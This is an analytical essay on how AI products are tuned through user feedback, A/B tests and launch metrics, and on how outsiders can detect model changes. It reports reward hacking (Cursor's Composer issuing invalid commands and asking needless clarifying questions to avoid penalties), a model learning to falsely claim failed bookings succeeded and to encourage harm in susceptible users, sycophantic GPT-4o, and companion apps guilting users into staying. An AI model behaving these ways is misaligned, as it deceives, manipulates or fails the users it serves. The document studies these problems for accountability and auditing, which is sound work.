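Programmers give a coding assistant clearer feedback, because they either accept its code or reject it. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handles more than 400 million requests a day, and they give a simplified version of its reward signal. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then:

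expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. If Cursor cut the penalty to 0.10, the threshold would fall to about 12% and programmers would be interrupted more often. They might notice this, but they could not work out which number had changed.

The training method needs feedback on the current version of the model, and feedback on the previous version loses much of its value after each update. Cursor therefore has to keep giving users new versions, in cycles of one and a half to two hours. Jackson and colleagues call this approach unusual. They write that most other providers train on fixed data or pay people to label it, and release a new model every few months.

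The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. That looks like a real improvement for users, though the post doesn't give a margin of error. GitHub uses similar metrics for its Copilot assistant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. Counting kept characters is sensible because people sometimes accept code and then delete it.

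A model trained on good metrics can still learn odd behavior. Cursor's other model, Composer, which learned to issue invalid commands to avoid a penalty, also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward penalized Composer for writing bad code but not for writing none. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward. Users could easily have thought Composer was just being careful to check their instructions.

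Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. If it goes ahead, two customers could use differently trained models under the same name, and an audit of one model would not cover the other.

### Ad text tested on advertisers

Meta has used reinforcement learning to improve a model that writes ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two versions of the model. Meta trained the older version to imitate curated examples, and trained the newer one, AdLlama, on data about how past ads had performed. From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one version or the other, then compared their results on Facebook's mobile feed.

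Meta assigned advertisers to the test's two arms, but the results also depended on the people who saw the ads, because an ad performs well only if they respond to it. A record that listed only the advertisers would leave out the people the ads were meant to persuade. Their interests can differ from the advertisers', and Meta chose to measure the advertisers' returns.

### What users noticed in 2026

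In April 2026 Anthropic's public web pages stopped listing Claude Code, its coding assistant, as part of the Pro subscription. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, could find no official announcement. Anthropic's head of growth later explained that the change was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026), and called it a mistake to have changed the public pages for a test of that size. Anthropic changed the pages back, but Willison pointed out that the test was apparently still running, no longer visible to the public.

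This test concerned price and access, not the model's behavior. Still, most people learned of it only because someone had edited the wrong pages, and correcting those pages made the test harder to see.

Claude Code users had also been complaining for weeks that the product was getting worse. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". When Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a post from March about the setting that controls how much the model reasons. It had lowered the default, but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes:

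- **Reasoning effort.** On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium to reduce long waits, and explained this in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.
- **Memory of earlier reasoning.** From March 26 Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
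- **System prompt.** On April 16 Anthropic told the model to keep most final responses under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic presents these as ordinary product changes, not A/B tests, but they would cause similar problems for an auditor. The model's name stayed the same when its behavior changed. None of the three changes affected the API, which developers use to send prompts directly to the model, so an outsider testing Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong.

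Anthropic's own staff also struggled to diagnose the problems, because each change affected different users at different times and the complaints looked like normal variation. An unrelated internal experiment made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Staff took more than a week to find the cause, and Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. As with Meta's emergency changes to its news feed, an auditor would need a dated list of every change and experiment in effect at the time.

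Anthropic has promised broader evaluations and more gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. Gradual rollouts expose fewer users to a bad version. They also put more users on different versions at the same time, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare their observations.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October 21 more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries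 at 83.)

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. If several advertisers fit, it shows the most relevant ad first. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or next to sensitive topics such as health and politics. Facebook delivers ads in much the same way, but people often tell a chatbot things they would never post on a social network.

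OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and it puts ads in a labeled box separate from the answer. Outsiders can partly test the promise by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and counting how often advertisers' brands come up. Both accounts would have to use the same model, since paid plans may offer different ones.

Ads could also influence answers indirectly, by affecting which version of ChatGPT OpenAI releases. If one version steered conversations toward shopping slightly more often than another, it would earn more from ads even if no advertiser influenced any particular answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI chooses versions this way, and the company says it optimizes answers for helpfulness. But auditors can't tell by prompting ChatGPT whether ad revenue, or anything closely tied to it, is among the metrics OpenAI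 uses to decide what to launch.

Advertisers get totals for views, clicks and spending, updated about every 15 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. They can add tracking codes to their links to follow what visitors from ChatGPT do next, but OpenAI does not give them anyone's chats. Users can see which ads they have received and why they got a particular one. OpenAI's announcement of the test does not mention a public ad library, though the EU's decision to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine may force the company to create one. Without a library, researchers would have to buy ads or recruit volunteers, as they did with Facebook.

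In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users dismissed ads. It cited these results as grounds for expanding to more countries, but did not define the metrics, give any figures or describe a comparison group. "No impact" could mean that a large test found an effect close to zero, or that the test was too small to detect one. The dismissal rate may be low because people ignore the ads.

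OpenAI lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Comparing these users with everyone else would not show what ads do, because they chose to turn ads off and also have a lower message limit. A holdout group would be much better. OpenAI could keep randomly chosen users free of ads for a year, leave their message limit unchanged, and compare their trust and habits with those of users who get ads.

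### When the ad is part of the answer

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works personalized product ads into its replies. They gave 179 participants a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and rated the responses with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. A later article, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), reports that many participants felt the AI had influenced their decisions.

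The ratings are the most worrying part, because a company that used them as its launch metric would have had a reason to leave the labels off. It also could not have learned from the ratings how people would feel once they found out.

The study used a research system, so it is not evidence about ChatGPT, where ads are labeled and sit outside the answer. It may become more relevant as ad formats change. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Smartly was helping to build a conversational ad format for ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI started testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). If users talk to the ad itself, a box around it will do less to separate advertising from advice.

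### What companies choose to disclose

Companies that disclose a test voluntarily usually publish only part of the experiment record, and the missing parts vary:

| Test | Size | Results | Checks for harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's selection of replies | Groups of about 10,000 new users | Figures, mostly with margins of error | None reported |
| Cursor's new Tab model | Not given | Two figures, no margins of error | None reported |
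| Claude Code and the Pro plan | About 2% of new sign-ups | None given at the time | None reported |
| Early ads in ChatGPT | Not given | "No impact" on trust, without figures | Trust metrics, undefined |

Release notes can help outsiders a little. ChatGPT's notes recorded when the ad test started and which users it covered, according to TechTactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out*. Outsiders can use the start date to compare the product before and after the change, but they can't learn from it which other versions the company tried or why it preferred this one.

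Companies also choose which tests to write about, and they mostly write about successes. If their success rate is close to Microsoft's one in three, most of their tests never appear in public. Chai was unusually open about its unsuccessful tests. It reported, for example, that training its selection model to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

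Cursor and Anthropic deserve some credit for describing their failures in enough detail for other companies to learn from them. But both published their accounts after fixing the problems, too late to help users protect themselves. In 2025, OpenAI also waited to publish its account of a GPT-4o update that flattered users until after it had withdrawn the update.

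## What goes wrong when user approval decides which model is released?

OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and began removing it the following Monday. By its own account, OpenAI chose a bad version because users in a test had seemed to like it.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

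OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.3 and 0.8. With no weight on ratings, training favors the honest answer. With 30% of the weight on ratings:

honest answer = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

flattering answer = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66

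Training now favors flattery, although the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Results from the automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

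*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

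The two accounts differ on what this team reported. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI overlooked the problem or overruled the people who saw it. The Slack messages and the record of the launch decision would probably settle this.

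Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring GG, the previous version from late March, which took about 24 hours. GG was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. An A/B test of HH against GG could have measured only how much more sycophantic HH was, because comparing a new version with the current one can't detect a fault they share.

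OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret being flattered, but not if they keep enjoying it. A few days later, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let interested users try some updates early, and treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to explain the known limitations of small updates, which is the only one of these promises that outsiders can easily check.

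### What outsiders could have known, and when

| Fact | When it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had updated GPT-4o | April 25, when Altman posted on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality" |
| The new version flattered users | The same weekend, through ordinary use |
| OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback | The following week, in its first statement |
| Ratings had served as an extra reward signal, the A/B test was favorable, and some testers had doubts | May 2, in its longer account |
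| Users had returned to HH more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel about its sycophancy | November 2025, in the press |

Public tests for sycophancy already existed, so outsiders could have measured the model's flattery within days, but they could not have learned why OpenAI released it. OpenAI concedes that its release notes said too little about the changes. Its May account did not mention that HH had made users return more often. That became public six months later, after employees talked to reporters.

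### Can selection favor flattery if nobody trains for it?

OpenAI had trained this version on user ratings, so the case doesn't show whether choosing among versions would be enough on its own to make a model sycophantic. But there is reason to think it could be. Changing one line of a system prompt can affect every answer, so each new version differs from the last in ways nobody intended. Some of these unintended changes will make users more likely to return, and a company that always keeps the version with the best return rate will keep them, much as natural selection preserves useful mutations. Making a model more helpful is hard, and it may be easier to bring users back by agreeing with them, ending answers with a follow-up question or never admitting ignorance.

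How far this goes depends on how closely the behavior is tied to the metric. If both vary across candidate versions along a bell curve, choosing the best of five candidates shifts the behavior by an average of:

shift per launch = 1.16 × correlation × spread

The 1.16 is how far the best of five random draws tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. Suppose the rate at which candidates endorse false claims has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a correlation of 0.3 with the measured return rate. Each launch then adds about 0.35 points to the rate of false endorsements. Ten launches add about 3.5 points if each builds on the last and nobody checks that rate. If endorsing false claims drove users away, the correlation would be negative and the same process would lower the rate.

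The argument assumes that companies select for return visits. OpenAI gave them weight in this case, but makers of coding assistants can select for code that users accept instead, and managers can overrule any metric. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default, and some users complained that it was cold. But the pressure continued in October, when the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

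It also assumes that flattery brings people back, which is harder to establish. HH had a better return rate, but engineers had also tried to improve its science, coding and intuition, any of which might explain the difference. HH's most vocal users also hated the flattery.

Even if both assumptions hold, selection is weak compared with training. Choosing one of five versions conveys at most 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5), while training can draw on millions of ratings. For now, training on feedback therefore seems the more likely source of sycophancy. Selection matters mainly because an A/B test that rewards approval won't remove the sycophancy that training introduced, and may favor it.

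### What a model can learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which also produced the users' feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the Llama model on the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback.

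Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly to hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they gave positive feedback when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and give everyone else sensible advice, because this earned the most reward and it could identify the susceptible users from the text.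 It also learned to do this when the notes differed in other ways, without describing anyone as gullible.

This would barely show up in averages. If the model encouraged harm in every conversation with the susceptible 2% and in no others, the overall rate would be 2%. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harm but raised the model's test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model often helped more, but in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them.

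No real users took part, and the researchers set up the feedback so that harmful answers would be rewarded. User approval was also the only reward in the basic experiments, whereas OpenAI combined it with others. Williams and colleagues fairly reply that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small fraction of users. The experiments show that training on user approval can lead a model to target particular users, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

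### Do people prefer a flatterer?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on real people. It first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time.

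In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

| Average rating | Agreeable version compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
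| "I was in the right" | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize, make amends or change | 10% lower |
| Quality of the responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The 13% is a gap of about 0.6 points on the scale, so it does not mean that 13% more people would return. The researchers asked about intentions and did not track later use. Participants were about as likely to mention objectivity or fairness when describing the agreeable version as when describing the critical one. This is a problem for any company that relies on ratings, because people can't mark an answer down for flattery they haven't noticed.

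These results are hard to apply to launch decisions because the critical version condemned people instead of giving balanced advice. Part of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being scolded, and a tactful, honest chatbot might be rated as highly as the flattering one. Companies also usually compare versions that differ much less than these did, so the difference in ratings would probably be smaller. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the study in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. It also found that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

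### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

AI products can also keep users in ways other than flattery. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in short chats on six popular apps, with 200 goodbyes on each. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic to keep the user there.

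PolyBuzz did this in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. (The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves Flourish out. With it, the average is 31%.)

De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's result as support for their view that an app's behavior depends on what its makers want. One app is weak evidence for that, and Chai fits the pattern poorly, because it has published its methods for selecting engaging replies yet had the lowest rate of the other five apps. We can't tell from the rates alone whether a company wrote these tactics into its product, selected for them in tests, or used a model that had learned them from fiction.

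The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a custom-built companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes:

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
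| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

People stayed out of curiosity or to express annoyance, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. A company that counted messages would record all of these as engagement.

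In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticize it to others. A company that selects for long conversations might keep a tactic that a company selecting for return visits would drop. Similarly, the version that lengthened conversations most in Chai's tests did the least for return visits. The curiosity hook is more worrying than the needy or coercive replies because it held people longest and drew milder reactions, so even a company that watched for departing users might keep it.

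### How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

Cheng and De Freitas both measured people during or just after one conversation. Effects like these can shrink a great deal in everyday use. Political persuasion is a good example. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which leading models changed people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, but he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world.

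*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) has since tested one form of it directly in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group got a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another got an ordinary chatbot, and the third got an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

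If the groups were about the same size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so the stealth effect could be zero and is unlikely to be much above 0.12. This is good evidence that a chatbot couldn't quietly change most users' politics over a couple of months. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people to talk about politics.

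The result is much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because Kalla's chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them, and people may resist the first far more than the second. Exposure also differs, since economic policy may seldom come up by chance, but people bring their own quarrels and plans to a chatbot because they want an opinion. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that the effects Cheng measured would be as large after weeks of normal use. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test, with people assigned to a more or less flattering assistant for two months.

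The experiment's reported results also concern political attitudes, not how attached people became to the chatbot. The evidence on attachment is mostly correlational. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used it more. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed for months. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites a finding that conversations continue for longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The cause is unclear here too, because people with strong delusions may both talk for longer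 and draw more agreement.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Kalla's average of 0.034 standard deviations would result if 3.4% of participants had shifted by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would presumably have been ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure how much illness ChatGPT caused.

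A study of 3,160 people would include about two such users, far too few to compare. An A/B test with 500,000 users per arm would include about 350 in each, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of roughly a fifth in their number. OpenAI could use such a test to compare a more and a less flattering version, but outsiders would need the company's help.

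## What can outsiders detect in a deployed model without the company's help?

Outsiders can query a company's product as often as they can afford, though they can't assign its users to different versions. With enough answers, they can try to work out whether a model has changed since last month and whether different users are getting different models. Detecting a change has become very cheap, at least for models available through an API. Finding a hidden arm of an A/B test is much harder, especially if few users are in it.

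### Has the model changed?

Language models generate text partly at random, so an auditor has to collect many answers on two occasions, or from two services, and test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to do this with text alone. Their test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the two texts agree. It then calculates:

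difference = average agreement within sample 1 + average agreement within sample 2 − 2 × average agreement between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose pairs of answers agree at 12 positions on average within the first sample, 13 within the second, and only 10 between the two. The result is 12 + 13 − (2 × 10) = 5. To check whether this could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the samples many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a result of 5 or more, the models probably differ.

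Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by compressing them to make them cheaper to run. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the median detection rate was 77.4%. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven services gave detectably different answers, and each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider knew of the research before publication.

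Even a cheap audit becomes expensive if it runs every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using token probabilities. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs report the highest of these. The researchers send the letter "x", request a single token and record the logarithms of the probabilities. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages over many requests:

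change score = the average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and another from −1.2 to −1.0, the score is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, report the probabilities of a model's possible next words. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses "border inputs", prompts for which a model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. The auditor sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model chooses only between those two words. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

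Suppose five such prompts each produce "Yes" half the time and "Sure" half the time, and the auditor sends each prompt three times. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that each prompt produces the same word in all three of its responses is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. An auditor who sees this result can be fairly sure that the model has changed.

Both teams tested their methods on small models that they had altered, sometimes by as little as one step of extra training. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork:

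| Method | What the auditor needs | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An API that reports them | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text, with the temperature at zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Algebra questions from a benchmark | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The border-input figures come from the later paper, which used more models, so the comparison is approximate. Auditors must also find new border inputs for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending every service the same ordinary prompts and accumulating evidence over time.

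Both teams also monitored live services. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, but they counted only shifts with a score above 1, so they could have missed smaller updates. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 services changed within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

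These methods can detect a change but can't identify its cause. New hardware and a retrained model can both produce a detectable change, so an auditor has to follow up by testing the behavior that matters, such as sycophancy.

### Is another model answering some of the requests?

A service can also send a fraction of its requests to a different model. Researchers have mostly studied this as a form of cheating, in which a reseller advertises an expensive model and sometimes substitutes a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that mixing the two at random makes the substitution harder to detect. An A/B test produces a similar mixture without any intent to cheat, so methods for catching resellers might also reveal undisclosed test variants.

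Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits or strings to detect whether it answers some requests with a different model from the one it advertises. Language models are bad at producing random output, and different models favor different outputs. If the substitute often produces strings that the advertised model almost never does, a few of those strings are enough to reveal it. The number of queries needed roughly doubles when the substitute's share of requests halves. For a typical pair of clearly different models, about 8 queries were enough to detect a substitute that answered 40% of requests, and about 64 were enough at 5%.

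Closely related models are harder to tell apart because most strings could have come from either. The auditor has to measure a small shift in how often each string appears, and halving the share of requests the substitute answers then quadruples the number of queries needed. In one experiment, the substitute answered 30% of requests, and researchers detected it with 80 queries 85% of the time on average. That average excludes 54 of 272 pairs of models, which the researchers set aside as too similar. The versions in an A/B test may well be that similar, since they are often variants of one model.

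Other methods reliably detect a substitute model only when it answers a larger share of requests. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by how they recall numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge. Substitutes of the same class as the advertised model had to answer between 22% and 55% of requests before two rounds of testing would catch them 95% of the time.

A positive result doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers also choose different temperatures, system prompts and software, usually without documenting them (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Gao's test can also miss cheating, because its results apply only to the samples evaluated. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes this limit after applying the test to unofficial resellers.

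In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks, even though they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak (Chauvin et al., 2026).

### How many questions would it take to find version B?

In the invented A/B test, version A endorses 10% of users' false claims and version B endorses 12%. Suppose an auditor knows which accounts are on which version, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual formula gives:

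answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, the middle term measures the randomness in the answers, and the last term is the gap squared. A small research team could collect this many answers.

But outsiders seldom know who is on which version. If 5% of requests go to B and the auditor sees only the mixture, the average rate of endorsement is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 12% = 10.1%. The auditor would have to compare this with a sample from before the test began:

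answers per sample = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.101 × 0.899) / (0.101 − 0.10)² ≈ 1.4 million

The gap is 20 times smaller, so each sample has to be about 370 times larger. At one cent per answer, the two samples would cost roughly $28,000. Any unrelated change that moved the rate by a tenth of a point would also ruin the comparison.

Well-run A/B tests keep each user on the same version, so an auditor with one account might never see version B, no matter how many questions they ask. If 5% of accounts are on B, the chance that at least one of 59 randomly chosen accounts is on it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

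The auditor still has to recognize that account. Testing 59 accounts at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold. That requires about 4,100 answers per account, or some 240,000 in total. To finish within the 28-day test, the auditor would have to ask about 145 questions a day from every account, which might make the company suspicious.

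Sorting the accounts first, using a fingerprint such as random strings, and then pooling the answers in each group might be more efficient. With 1,000 accounts, about 50 would be on B, and asking 77 questions through each of those would supply the 3,800 answers. This works only if the fingerprint can distinguish two close variants through an ordinary chat window, which is unclear because the studies above tested developers' services and resellers.

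### When tests leaked through the browser

Outsiders could once find some website A/B tests much more easily because Optimizely, a popular testing service, sent each visitor's browser the full list of a site's experiments, including versions the visitor would never see. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman searched for these lists in a January 2016 crawl of 100,000 leading websites and found about 51,471 experiments on 3,306 of the sites.

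The New York Times was testing the headline "Turkey's Prime Minister Quits in Rift With President" against "Premier to Quit Amid Turkey's Authoritarian Turn", and two nonprofits were testing different default donations. Reisman could read the versions and the audiences from the code without using statistics, but the code did not show why a site preferred one version.

A company that runs an assistant doesn't need to send any such list. Its server looks up the user's version, runs the corresponding model and returns only the text of the answer. A test of a new button may still leave traces because the browser has to draw the button, but a test of the model's tone or system prompt can run entirely on the server.

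### The API and the app

Most of these methods rely on an API that lets the auditor set the temperature, limit the answer's length and start each conversation fresh. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only a fixed user interface and can't control how the model samples its words.

An API can also behave differently from the app. In 2026, Anthropic made changes that worsened Claude Code but did not change the API. Providers can restrict API access too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token check there, though not on OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues noticed this but do not report a reason.

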